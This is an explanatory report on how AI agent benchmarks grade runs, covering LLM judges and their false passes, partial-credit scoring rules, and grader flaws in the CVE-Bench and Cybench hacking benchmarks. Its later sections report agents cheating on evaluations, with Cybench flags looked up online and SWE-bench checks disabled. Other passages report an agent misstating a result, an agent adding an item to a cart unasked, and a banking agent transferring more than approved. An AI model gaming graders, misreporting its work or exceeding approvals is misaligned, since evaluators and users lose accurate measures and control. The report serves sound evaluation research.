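Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase published the Universal Verifier in April 2026. It first has a language model write a rubric from the task alone. In early versions, one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to choose criteria that the run already met. Rosset and colleagues also had to stop the model from inventing requirements. For a task about finding a concert and songs by the performers, an early rubric required ticket information and links that the user had not asked for. Better rubrics alone produced about half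 of the gain in agreement with human graders.

The verifier then rates every screenshot against every criterion and examines the most relevant ones for each. WebJudge picks a single set of screenshots for the whole task, so evidence for a minor requirement may be left out. The verifier scores the rubric twice, once from the agent's text and actions and once with the screenshots, and uses the screenshots where the two conflict. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on earlier results by 6.2%, but the research abstract on its screen gave 2.8%.

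It reports a process score and an outcome separately, so that credit for a good attempt doesn't count as success. The process score is the share of rubric points the agent earned, and it doesn't penalise the agent for obstacles outside its control. The outcome is a yes or no on whether the user got what they asked for. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it can't pass may receive full marks for process and a fail for outcome.

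A separate check looks for side effects that could not be predicted when the rubric was written. One agent, asked to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, also put the sensor in the shopping cart. Grading this way takes far more computation than one call to a judge. A typical run with 47 screenshots needed 65 model calls.

### How much of the gain comes from a newer model

Rosset and colleagues tested the graders on two sets of runs by Fara-7B. Microsoft's experts labelled 140 runs, and contractors managed by Browserbase labelled 106 runs on Online-Mind2Web. The table's last column applies the score formula to the rates from Microsoft's set, assuming an agent that truly succeeds 30% of the time.

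| Grader and underlying model | FPR, Microsoft set | TPR, Microsoft set | FPR, Browserbase set | TPR, Browserbase set | Score for a true 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 76% | 60% | 88% | 54% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 56% | 28% | 82% | 24% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 67% | 40% | 88% | 36% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 43% | 26% | 71% | 18% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 68% | 8% | 69% | 21% |

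The 54% figure can understate how much WebVoyager's judge inflates success rates. On WebVoyager's own tasks, the judge passed 98% to 99% of the runs that the Universal Verifier accepted. If a judge passes 95% of successful runs and 45% of failed ones, a true success rate of 30% becomes a reported 60%. Real successes contribute 28.5 points and false passes 31.5, so more than half of the reported successes are failures.

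The Universal Verifier almost eliminates false passes on Microsoft's set, but it also rejects about a third of the successful runs and would report 21% for the same agent. WebJudge with o4-mini comes closest to the true rate only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel at that success rate. If the Universal Verifier's error rates also hold for Fara-7B's WebVoyager runs, the 37.9% it reports there corresponds to a true rate of about 49% to 55%. The original judge would then have overstated Fara-7B's success by 20 to 26 points rather than 37.

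Much of the fall in false passes comes from the newer model. When Rosset and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 in WebVoyager's judge and changed nothing else, the false pass rate dropped from 45% to 10% on one set and from 60% to 28% on the other. But the judge also passed fewer good runs, so some of the improvement came from it being stricter overall.

The difference TPR − FPR measures how well a grader separates good runs from bad. On Microsoft's set, the new model raised the WebVoyager judge's score on this measure from 0.31 to 0.46. The Universal Verifier scored 0.67, so the model accounts for about two fifths of the gain. On Browserbase's set, the new model raised the judge's score from 0.28 to 0.54 and the Universal Verifier scored 0.61, so the model accounts for nearly four fifths. Rosset and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, an explanation that fits Microsoft's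 set better than Browserbase's. The newer model slightly lowered WebJudge's score on both sets, so a stronger model does not reliably make a better judge.

These rates are based on few runs. The reported accuracies imply that only about 60 of Microsoft's runs were failures and about 17 of Browserbase's were successes. All of the runs came from one small agent.

The contractors also changed some of their labels after reading the verifier's verdict and reasoning, which they hadn't seen when they first graded. Of the 34 outcome labels they changed, 31 went from success to failure. The Universal Verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had first called successes, but only 35% of those they still called successes afterwards. One contractor had approved a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set the right filters, then saw that the results showed a cheaper car.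 The verifier was clearly right about that run, but labels that people give after reading a grader's reasoning are a weaker test of that grader.

### Why models tend to approve

False passes also have causes other than missing evidence. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) tested models from more than 13 families as judges of web, desktop and robot tasks. They found a general tendency to approve flawed runs, which they call agreement bias. Some judges caught only half of the failures. In one example, the judge approved a flawed attempt to put the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart and wrote a justification for it.

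The bias persisted across more than 28 prompt designs, and neither longer reasoning nor majority voting removed it. Asking for a plain success-or-failure verdict made it worse. Yet when Andrade and colleagues asked the models to describe a good run before showing them the agent's work, the models usually did so correctly. The researchers suggest that training on human approval may teach models to confuse what is true with what pleases people, but they didn't test this explanation.

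Their remedy is to have the judge first use the model's existing knowledge to describe what the agent should do, given only the task and the opening screenshot, and then grade the run against that description. This raised the share of failures caught by up to 25 points and accuracy by up to 14. WebJudge's key points and the Universal Verifier's rubric also set the standard before the model sees the agent's work.

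### AgentRewardBench and its human labels

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) tests model judges on 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks, including WebArena, each labelled by human experts. At publication, no judge had a precision above 70%, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. Experts rated 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's WebArena runs as successful, while the rule-based checks passed 30.8% and a GPT-4o judge passed 64.1%.

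Xue and colleagues later raised the precision to 82.0% using WebJudge with o4-mini, but it passed only 47.8% of the successful sessions, and its success rates differed from the experts' by 10.5 points on average. The GPT-4o judge had a lower precision, 69.8%, but a smaller gap of 8.1 points.

Some of the human labels are also wrong. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 runs that the original annotators had labelled successful and judged eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to find the item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a mobile screenshot. The sample is small, so the share of wrong success labels could be from about 14% to 44%, and the recheck relied on one person's judgement under Microsoft's guidelines. These errors make lenient judges look more accurate than they are, because a false pass counts as correct when the human annotator made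 the same mistake.

### A verifier that inspects the machine

The judges described so far work from a recording. VeriCUA, which Sun and colleagues published in October 2026, can also examine the computer or phone after the agent has finished. It writes a rubric, then opens files, queries databases or takes new screenshots to check each requirement. It can use the agent's statement that it has finished to decide where to look, but doesn't accept that statement by itself as proof that a requirement was met. It abstains when the evidence is inconclusive.

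Sun and colleagues compared it with their baseline judge, which received only the final screenshot, and with a checking script that a model wrote for each task. All three used the same underlying model, and the official graders were again the reference.

| False pass rate | AndroidWorld (phone apps) | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Generated script | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
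| VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |

VeriCUA rejected about 80% of the false claims of completion. In one case, the agent had recorded three video clips when the user wanted one, and both of the other judges passed the run. Part of VeriCUA's advantage comes from its abstentions, on 18% to 30% of runs, which Sun and colleagues count as fails. On OSWorld, it passed slightly fewer of the successful runs than the screenshot judge, 71.3% compared with 75.0%. On AndroidWorld, it passed more of the successful runs and rejected more of the false claims.

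The official graders also made mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that OSWorld's official grader had wrongly failed about 18 of the 28 runs that were counted as false passes for VeriCUA. Counting those runs as successes would lower VeriCUA's false pass rate on OSWorld from 13.9% to about 5.5%.

VeriCUA helps less when it has only a recording of the run. On 1,019 runs with human labels, its accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On the 284 hardest of these runs, the figures were 70.4% and 57.0%. But a single call to the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7% on the hard runs and 89.7% on the full set. VeriCUA uses roughly ten times as much computation as a single-call judge, so switching to a better model may be more efficient when the machine is no longer available to inspect.

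### Judges that match people or are stricter

Model judges can also be stricter than people. In *VeriWeb* (2025), the VeriGUI Team had people rescore 50 answers that a model had already scored from 0 to 10. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.92, and 92% of the pairs differed by no more than two points. Where they differed, the model was usually stricter. People gave at least 8 points to nine of the ten answers that the model had scored between 6 and 8. VeriWeb's tasks have fixed answers, so its judge can compare the agent's text with a known result instead of working out what happened from screenshots.

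*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports a model that was slightly harsher than people. When rating the quality of the benchmark's tasks and rubrics, GPT-5.6 Sol gave an average of 4.27 out of 5, while two experts gave averages of 4.46 and 4.53. These ratings are weak evidence of how the model would grade an agent's run.

Agreement was much lower in *BrowserArena* (2025), where people and models chose the better of two agents' attempts at the same task. On 25 comparisons, GPT-4o matched the original human choice 68% of the time and o4-mini 58%. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79% when it received only the written record of each run, without the screen recordings. It fell to 48% with only the recordings, although its reported confidence was higher.

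## Partial credit in TheAgentCompany and PaperBench

Partial credit can make a score misleading even when the grader judges every step correctly, because an agent can earn most of the points while finishing few of the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. On average it earns 90% of the points, but it completes all ten steps only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

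The gap depends on how the steps are related and what each is worth:

| Ten-step task | Average credit | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, each right 90% of the time | 90% | 35% |
| The same, but a failed step makes all later steps fail | 59% | 35% |
| All ten steps succeed or fail together, 90% of the time | 90% | 90% |
| Nine steps always right, the last right 10% of the time | 91% | 10% |
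| The same, with the last step worth half the points | 55% | 10% |

The gap between the average score and the completion rate is smaller when steps depend on each other and larger when easy steps carry most of the points. A reader who doesn't know how the tasks are structured can infer very little about the completion rate from the average. For example, an agent that averages 90% on tasks with ten equal steps could have finished 90% of the tasks, or none of them if it missed exactly one step in every run.

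Li and colleagues tested eight agents on the 842 tasks of SkillForgeBench. The agents met between 70.0% and 85.7% of the individual requirements but completed only 12.6% to 40.9% of the tasks in full. If the same agents are at the ends of both ranges, these completion rates are about what we would expect if each task had six requirements and an agent's success on each was independent of the others.

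In their data, when the agents received written guidance on how to do the work, the share of requirements they met rose by a similar amount for every agent, between 5.1 and 7.4 points. But full completions rose by 19.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and only 5.8 for the weaker Haiku 4.5. The same arithmetic explains this difference. On a task with ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the full completion rate from 35% to 60%, while raising it from 70% to 75% raises the full completion rate from 3% to 6%.

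### TheAgentCompany's checkpoints

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company with its own code repository, shared documents, project tracker and chat. Language models play the agent's coworkers. The 175 tasks cover programming, project management, finance, personnel and office administration.

Each task has checkpoints worth a set number of points. In one programming task, they test whether the agent copied the code of a database called JanusGraph, built the program and started its server. Short programs check most of these by inspecting files, websites and chats, and a language model grades deliverables that a program can't easily check. The score for a task is then

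score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × (1 if every checkpoint passed, otherwise 0)

An unfinished task therefore always scores below 0.5. An agent that earns nine of ten points scores 0.45, and earning the tenth raises the score to 1.

Xu and colleagues report this score next to the share of tasks completed. With both figures and the formula, readers can calculate the plain average share of points earned across all tasks, and the share earned on unfinished tasks alone.

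| Agent | Tasks completed | Reported score | Average share of points | Share of points on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 48.3% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 19.0% | 26.6% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 16.7% | 24.8% | 18% |
| GPT-4o in OWL RolePlay, a multi-agent scaffold | 4.0% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 15% |

The completion bonus halves the gap between the score and the completion rate, from 18 percentage points to 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the weakest agent in the table, the score is still nearly three times the completion rate. The bonus also makes the score harder to interpret, since Gemini's 39.3% is neither the share of tasks it completed nor the share of points it earned. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the table illustrates the scoring rule rather than what agents can do now.

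### Full marks for the wrong advice

A completion bonus is reliable only if the checkpoints behind it are. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, November 2026) audited nine benchmarks, including TheAgentCompany, in which a system applies written rules to particular cases.

In the task Xiao and Cai examined, three departments each have a $10,000 budget and want to buy equipment. The agent has to look up the prices, then tell each manager the total cost and whether the budget covers it. The grader searches each manager's chat for the expected total (11917, 5001 or 18780) but doesn't check what the agent said about the budget. Xiao and Cai put four sets of replies into the chats and ran the official grader on each.

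| Replies to the three managers | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct totals and judgements | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Correct totals, judgements left out | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Correct totals, judgements reversed | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Correct judgements, one total $1 too high | 2 of 4 | 0.25 |

In the third row, a manager who wants $18,780 of equipment is told that $10,000 is enough, and the run gets full credit. In the fourth row, every manager gets the right advice, but a $1 error in the reply loses the two points for that checkpoint and the completion bonus, leaving a score of ½ × 2/4, or 0.25.

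The runs that gave the reversed advice passed every checkpoint, so an all-or-nothing score would not have caught it. An outside contributor had already shown that the instructions and the grader did not match. The fix added the total cost to the instructions but did not change the grader.

A second TheAgentCompany task asks for a file with correct password records for five users. The grader counts the rows that match a stored record and accepts the file if there are exactly five, so a file with five copies of one valid row passes even though four users are missing. That checkpoint is worth two of the task's four points, so copying a row that was visible from the start could earn a score of 0.25 without any other progress.

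Xiao and Cai constructed these replies and files themselves, and in the budget task they had satisfied the first checkpoint in advance. Their tests show that the grader accepts such work but don't measure how often agents produce it.

They found a similar gap in WorkArena++, a benchmark of tasks in business software. One of its scheduling tasks allows at most an hour between consecutive requests, but the grader accepts up to 24 hours. Dong and colleagues' audit of the related WorkArena covered only rejected runs, so it could not have caught such an error.

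The largest error the audit found made scores too low. The grader for a set of tax questions in LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, deleted decimal points before checking the answer. When the correct answer was $259,487, it rejected "$259,487.00" and accepted "$2,594.87". It also rejected correct answers of zero. After Xiao and Cai fixed both problems, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

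### How PaperBench turns thousands of checks into one percentage

TheAgentCompany has a handful of checkpoints per task, while PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has hundreds. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference. The agent gets the paper and some clarifications from its authors, and has to write all the code from scratch without looking at the authors' own code. It never sees the rubric. Afterwards, the evaluators run the agent's code on a fresh machine, so that results the agent merely typed into a file don't count as reproduced.

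The rubric for each paper, which one of the paper's authors helped to write, is a tree. The root is the replication of the whole paper, the branches are its main contributions, and the leaves are specific pass-or-fail criteria. There are three kinds of leaf:

- **Code development:** the code appears to implement some part of the method correctly.
- **Execution:** that part ran when the evaluators started the agent's code.
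- **Result match:** the output agrees with a particular finding in the paper.

An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks each leaf 1 or 0. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it, and the root's score is the replication score.

In an invented rubric with two branches, "method" has weight 2 and "main experiment" has weight 3. The method branch has four equally weighted leaves and the agent passes three, so the branch scores 0.75. The experiment branch has leaves for writing the code (weight 1), running it (weight 1) and matching the published result (weight 2). The agent passes only the first, so the branch scores 0.25. The agent's replication score is (2 × 0.75 + 3 × 0.25)/5, or 45%, although the experiment never ran.

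Starace and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric could contain only result leaves, since replication means matching a paper's results. They added the other two kinds of leaf so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved.

### What a score of 40% contains

To set a human baseline, Starace and colleagues recruited people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three attempts at each averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work. The table breaks that score down and compares it with the score of OpenAI's o1 on all 20 papers, run with a scaffold that kept it working for the full 12 hours. It also gives the judge's F1 score on each kind of leaf, which combines precision with the share of satisfied criteria that the judge marks as satisfied.

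| | Leaves in all 20 rubrics | Judge's F1 | o1 | Best human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | 3,674 | 0.72 | 43.3% | 72.4% |
| Execution | 4,076 | 0.82 | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Result match | 566 | 0.94 | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Overall | 8,316 | 0.83 | 24.4% | 41.4% |

A score of about 40% meant that people had written nearly three quarters of the required code, run a fifth of what they needed to run and matched 9% of the results. They had not fully replicated any of the three papers, because matching every result in one paper would have raised the average for results to at least 33%. The o1 agent earned almost a quarter of the points without reproducing any result.

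Only 7% of the leaves are about results. Their share of the score depends on their weights rather than their number, but o1's scores give a rough idea of how the weight is distributed. o1 scored 43.3% on code, 4.5% on execution and 24.4% overall, so the code leaves must carry more than half of the total weight.

The judge is also least accurate on these leaves, since it has to decide whether code is correct by reading it. For long submissions, it reads only the files it considers most relevant. Starace and colleagues tested the judge on attempts at five papers that people had graded by hand, and concluded that it was a reasonable substitute for a human grader. Its accuracy, precision and recall were all 0.83, while random guessing had an F1 score of 0.49. Starace and colleagues don't report the judge's false pass rate.

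The weak agents' low scores limit how lenient the judge can have been. GPT-4o scored 4.1% overall, so the judge can't have passed more than about 4%, by weight, of the criteria that GPT-4o's submissions failed. This is reassuring for short submissions, which matter here because most of the models often stopped early. It is weak evidence about longer submissions, where the code may look right but be wrong.

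PaperBench Code-Dev is a version of PaperBench that grades only the code leaves and never runs the code. Grading costs about $10 per paper instead of $66. On Code-Dev, o1 scored 43.4%, compared with 24.4% on the full test, so a quoted PaperBench score is ambiguous without the version. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48, which is low given that code leaves supply more than half of the full score.

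### Current scores

Few developers have published recent results on PaperBench itself. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) included three PaperBench papers in a study of whether agents can work for a set length of time. The agents, which used Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, scored between 31.8% and 40.1%. These scores don't show how much models have improved since o1, because the agents were told to work for only five minutes in some runs, the judge was a different model, and some runs went ungraded.

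*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark with no connection to PaperBench despite the similar name, provides more informative figures. Experts wrote its 93 tasks based on papers in electromagnetics, chemistry, biology, robotics and other fields. As in PaperBench, the evaluators rerun the agent's work from scratch, but they grade only what the rerun produces, whereas PaperBench also gives points for code that looks correct. *PaperBenchX* reports the average rubric score and the share of tasks fully reproduced, defined as those that scored above 90%.

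| Model | Average score | Tasks fully reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 of 93 (14.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 of 93 (7.5%) |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7 of 93 (7.5%) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.5% | 7 of 93 (7.5%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.8% | 7 of 93 (7.5%) |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 of 93 (2.2%) |

For 71 of the tasks, none of the ten models tested produced a full reproduction. The agents usually lost the most points at the end, when they had to show that their output supported the paper's claim. Across all models, 304 runs scored at least 80% on both building the scientific model and running it, but only 53 of these (17%) were full reproductions. In one task on an optical component, GPT-6 Astra received full marks for running the simulation but 41.9% for the evidence it produced.

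*PRBench* (2026) describes 30 tasks based on published physics papers. The best agent scored 34%, but no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish.

### Gates, penalties and thresholds

When a benchmark scores a task as a plain average, an agent can make up for failing an essential requirement by meeting enough minor ones. Several benchmarks use other scoring rules.

Mind2Web 2, a benchmark of long web searches, uses a scoring method that *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) calls gate-then-average. Each branch of its rubric can have critical and non-critical items. If any critical item scores zero, the branch scores zero. If every critical item passes, the branch gets the average of its non-critical items.

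*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) grades 50 simulated banking tasks much as FrontierCode grades patches. A run that fails a mandatory requirement scores zero. On tasks with a single instruction, any other run gets the weighted share of all the criteria it met.

Gandhi and colleagues object that gates erase real progress. Their own benchmark has 120 PowerPoint tasks, one of which asks the agent to add a fourth virtual processor to a diagram. The agent added the new circle but put it in the wrong place and didn't update a related chart. Gate-then-average would give this run zero. PPT-Eval instead takes the average of the critical items and subtracts a penalty for missing non-critical ones:

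score = max(0, critical average − 0.3 × (1 − non-critical average))

The next table applies each rule to three invented runs on a task with four essential and two minor requirements, all of equal weight.

| Rule | 3 of 4 essential, both minor | All essential, 1 of 2 minor | No essential, both minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83% | 83% | 33% |
| TheAgentCompany | 42% | 42% | 17% |
| PPT-Eval | 75% | 85% | 0% |
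| Bank-World | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Gate-then-average | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| All-or-nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PPT-Eval's formula does what Gandhi and colleagues want, because it gives nothing for minor touches alone and still credits a run that does most of the essential work. People prepared attempts at 30 of the tasks with different degrees of completion, and the rubric scores ranked these attempts much as the people did (a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 is perfect). The average score is still higher than the success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 45% of the tasks with an average score of 57%, and human users completed 80% with an average of 90%.

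Whether a gate is too harsh depends on what a partly finished task is worth. A slide with a misplaced circle still saves its owner some work. But in one Bank-World run, an agent transferred $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650, and giving it credit for the arithmetic would make little sense. Partial credit for a correct decision can also hide a failure to carry it out. In 173 (30%) of the 574 single-instruction runs where the agent made the right main decision, it did not complete the required actions.

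But Bank-World's gates, like those that Cao and colleagues added to τ-bench, don't account for how serious a failure is. Five payments that were $20.47 below the approved amount also scored zero, because Bank-World requires the exact sum. The score therefore depends heavily on which requirements are mandatory, which is a judgement the benchmark's builder makes.

Even with gates, partial credit can change the ranking. On Bank-World's single-instruction tasks, Gemini 4 Argon had a higher average score than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.513 against 0.438), but Opus completed more runs in full (42.0% against 38.5%). Gemini passed the gates without earning full marks in 28 of its 200 runs, compared with four for Opus. Given Gemini's overall score, those 28 runs must have averaged about 0.91, so they were nearly complete. The uncertainty is too large to tell which model is better, but the completion rate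 would matter more to a buyer who needs finished work, and the average score to one who can fix small omissions.

Other benchmarks convert a partial score into a pass by setting a threshold. *AgencyBench* (2026) counts a task as passed at 60% of the marks. Under that rule, an agent that gets each of ten independent steps right 60% of the time would pass 63% of tasks but fully complete fewer than 1%. At 90% per step, it would pass 99.8% and complete 35%. Such a pass rate is more misleading than an average score because it looks like an ordinary success rate.

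*EverydayBench* (2026) requires a run to score at least 85% overall and at least 3 on every component of the rubric. It does not automatically fail a run for an isolated fault, such as citing a web page that the grader can't retrieve, because such a fault may matter little to the work as a whole.

### When partial credit is useful

Partial credit is most useful when nearly every run fails. In the original PaperBench experiments, the highest score for any listed run was 68%, so all-or-nothing grading would have given every agent zero. The replication scores in the main set-up ranged from 2.6% for o3-mini to 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference that matters to developers and anyone tracking the technology. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, divides its tasks into subtasks for the same reason. Four of the models in the PaperBenchX table finished seven tasks each, and only their average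 scores distinguish them.

Partial credit also helps show what a change to an agent did. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, describe three failed runs of one task that satisfied three, five and nine of its nine requirements. They also compared 1,946 pairs of runs, with the agent given written guidance in one run of each pair but not the other. In 879 pairs the guidance didn't change the pass-or-fail result, but the score rose by more than a tenth of the marks in 20.9% of those pairs and fell by more than a tenth in 18.7%. A developer looking only at success rates would have concluded that the guidance had no effect on those tasks.

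The record of actions for the run that met all nine requirements supported every item on the checklist, yet the task's official test rejected the file the run had saved. The checklist score is a weak guide to whether the work is finished. Given a randomly chosen passing run and a randomly chosen failing run, it ranks the passing one higher only about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for a judge who gives a single overall impression and 50% for chance.

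Partial scores can also be noisy. On one PaperBench paper, o3-mini's three attempts scored 68%, 54% and 14%.

Some newer benchmarks calculate partial credit without letting it affect the main result. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) counts a task as a success only if every requirement passes, whatever its partial score. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior-level software engineering, also calculates a partial score but ranks its 19 models by strict pass rate alone. WebArena-Pro's rubric also specifies which requirements depend on others, so an agent that fails a prerequisite gets no credit for later steps that rely on it and could not have worked. Starace and colleagues had suggested the same improvement for PaperBench, whose rubrics show dependencies only through the order of the items.

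## CVE-Bench and Cybench: false passes in tests of hacking ability

A successful attack usually leaves evidence that a program can check, so tests of hacking ability seem to need neither a rubric nor a judge. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, calls offensive success "self-certifying", meaning that a captured secret or a working attack is its own proof. But audits since 2025 have found many passes where agents produced the evidence without carrying out any attack, or carried out a different attack from the one the task was about.

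### What the two benchmarks check

Cybench has 40 challenges from past "capture the flag" competitions, in which people break into a deliberately vulnerable program or examine its files to find a hidden string, the flag. The grader compares the agent's answer with the correct string. This reliably shows whether the agent has the flag, but not how the agent got it.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in real web applications. The flaws come from a public catalogue, in which each entry is called a CVE. Kang, one of the developers, says in a talk that the team rebuilt 40 vulnerable systems in isolated containers and set the same eight attack goals for each. The goals include creating a particular file on the server and making the server unresponsive. The grader monitors the server and passes the run if the agent achieves at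 least one of the eight goals.

Errors in these graders can affect risk assessments as well as leaderboards. OpenAI lists CVE-Bench among the cybersecurity tests in its capability assessment of GPT-5.5 Instant, which is part of its programme for tracking severe risks.

### The repair of CVE-Bench

One of the eight goals is to extract information from the application's database. The original grader searched the database's log for a command typical of this attack. But a command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass without extracting anything. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that agents now have to retrieve data from a specific column. The change affects nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

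Another goal is to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether the server had been contacted, so an agent could pass by contacting it directly. The developers became suspicious when a fairly weak agent, built on GPT-4o, kept passing a complex task. They restricted the server to traffic from the web application, which affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%.

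Neither figure can be a change in the overall score, although Zhu and colleagues' checklist paper describes the larger one as an overestimate "in absolute terms", that is, in percentage points. Nine tasks make up 22.5% of a 40-task benchmark, so failing every run on them couldn't lower the overall score by 32.5 points. For the three server tasks, the limit is 7.5 points. If the developers measured the falls on the affected tasks alone, the first repair would lower an overall score by at most about 7 points and the second by less than 1. Seven points would still be a large error, since *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) puts the best published score at roughly 13%.

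Version 2.0 also fixed two tasks where the grader counted a failed login as a success, and one where anyone could open the administrator's page without a password. The containers now generate new secrets for each installation, so a model can't pass by reproducing secrets from its training data.

CVE-Bench can also miss successful attacks. Bulanek, whose company sells security testing, found several runs in which his agent had reported critical flaws but received a fail. The grader had crashed, and the benchmark's software recorded the crash as a failed attack. HAL similarly miscounted ungraded τ-bench runs as failures.

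### CAISI's review of old transcripts

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, searched the transcripts of its own past evaluations for undeserved passes. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

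CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a review tool, described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three language models reviewed each transcript, along with the original grade, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark. They rated their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. The tool may have missed others, so the results are lower bounds.

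| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code for the tests alone | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's version | Caused the required effect without the intended flaw | 4.8% |

CAISI concluded that successful cheating was "relatively rare" on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common. Every model it checked for flag guessing tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, but none guessed correctly.

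The percentages are shares of all runs, including failed ones, so false passes make up a larger share of the passes alone. For example, if agents had passed a fifth of their CVE-Bench runs, false passes in 4.8% of all runs would be 24% of the passes.

CAISI's version of CVE-Bench contains some of the public tasks and some private ones. Across 15 tasks, five models caused the required effect without exploiting the intended flaw, and several models found the same loopholes. GPT-4o, for instance, made one server unresponsive by overloading it. CAISI later acknowledged, in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, that its instructions had not told the models to use the intended flaw, so these agents had done the task as written.

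On Cybench, the tool found only four passes that relied on online answers, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Both models were among the most capable of the 11 reviewed. In a separate case, agents found a flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

### Looked-up flags on Cybench

A later study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), found far more cheating on Cybench. It tested 22 models with web search on 23 of the benchmark's medium-difficulty challenges. When the instructions didn't forbid cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved searching for published solutions or looking for the flag in the test's own files. Those 78 passes were 15% of all runs, compared with CAISI's 0.3%.

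Several differences probably contributed to the gap. Kouremetis and colleagues gave the agents dedicated search tools, tested newer models and used a broader definition of cheating. Their definition included any search that named the competition, even if nothing showed that the agent had used the results. Some of the 78 passes may therefore be real solutions. A language model and a pattern-matching program examined every transcript, and a person settled the cases where they still disagreed.

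Kouremetis and colleagues recommend reporting the share of clean passes, those without signs of cheating, alongside the ordinary pass rate. They also ran the models with a rule against cheating and with a stricter version that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. The results show that a low clean score doesn't prove a lack of ability. The table leaves out one model whose run under the ordinary rule was invalid.

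| Instructions | All passes, 21 models | Clean passes, 21 models | All passes, Claude Opus 4.8 | Clean passes, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 42.4% | 26.9% | 19 of 23 | 8 of 23 |
| Rule against cheating | 42.2% | 36.0% | 20 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| Stricter rule | 37.5% | 35.8% | 14 of 23 | 14 of 23 |

With no rule against cheating, Opus 4.8 solved 19 challenges, but only eight of them cleanly. When told not to cheat, it solved 20 without cheating. Counting its looked-up answers as failures would therefore have greatly understated its ability, while counting them as successes gave a score close to what it could achieve without cheating. Compared with the clean score under the ordinary rule, the score across the 21 models without a rule was about 6 points higher when cheating counted as success and 9 points lower when it counted as failure.

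Each model had one attempt at each challenge, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a score can change by about four challenges by chance. The rise from eight to 20 is much larger. The models may also have remembered some solutions from training, which a rule against searching can't prevent. Still, a copied flag is best treated as a missing measurement, and the evaluator has to rerun the challenge with the agent's access to the answer blocked to find out whether the agent can solve it.

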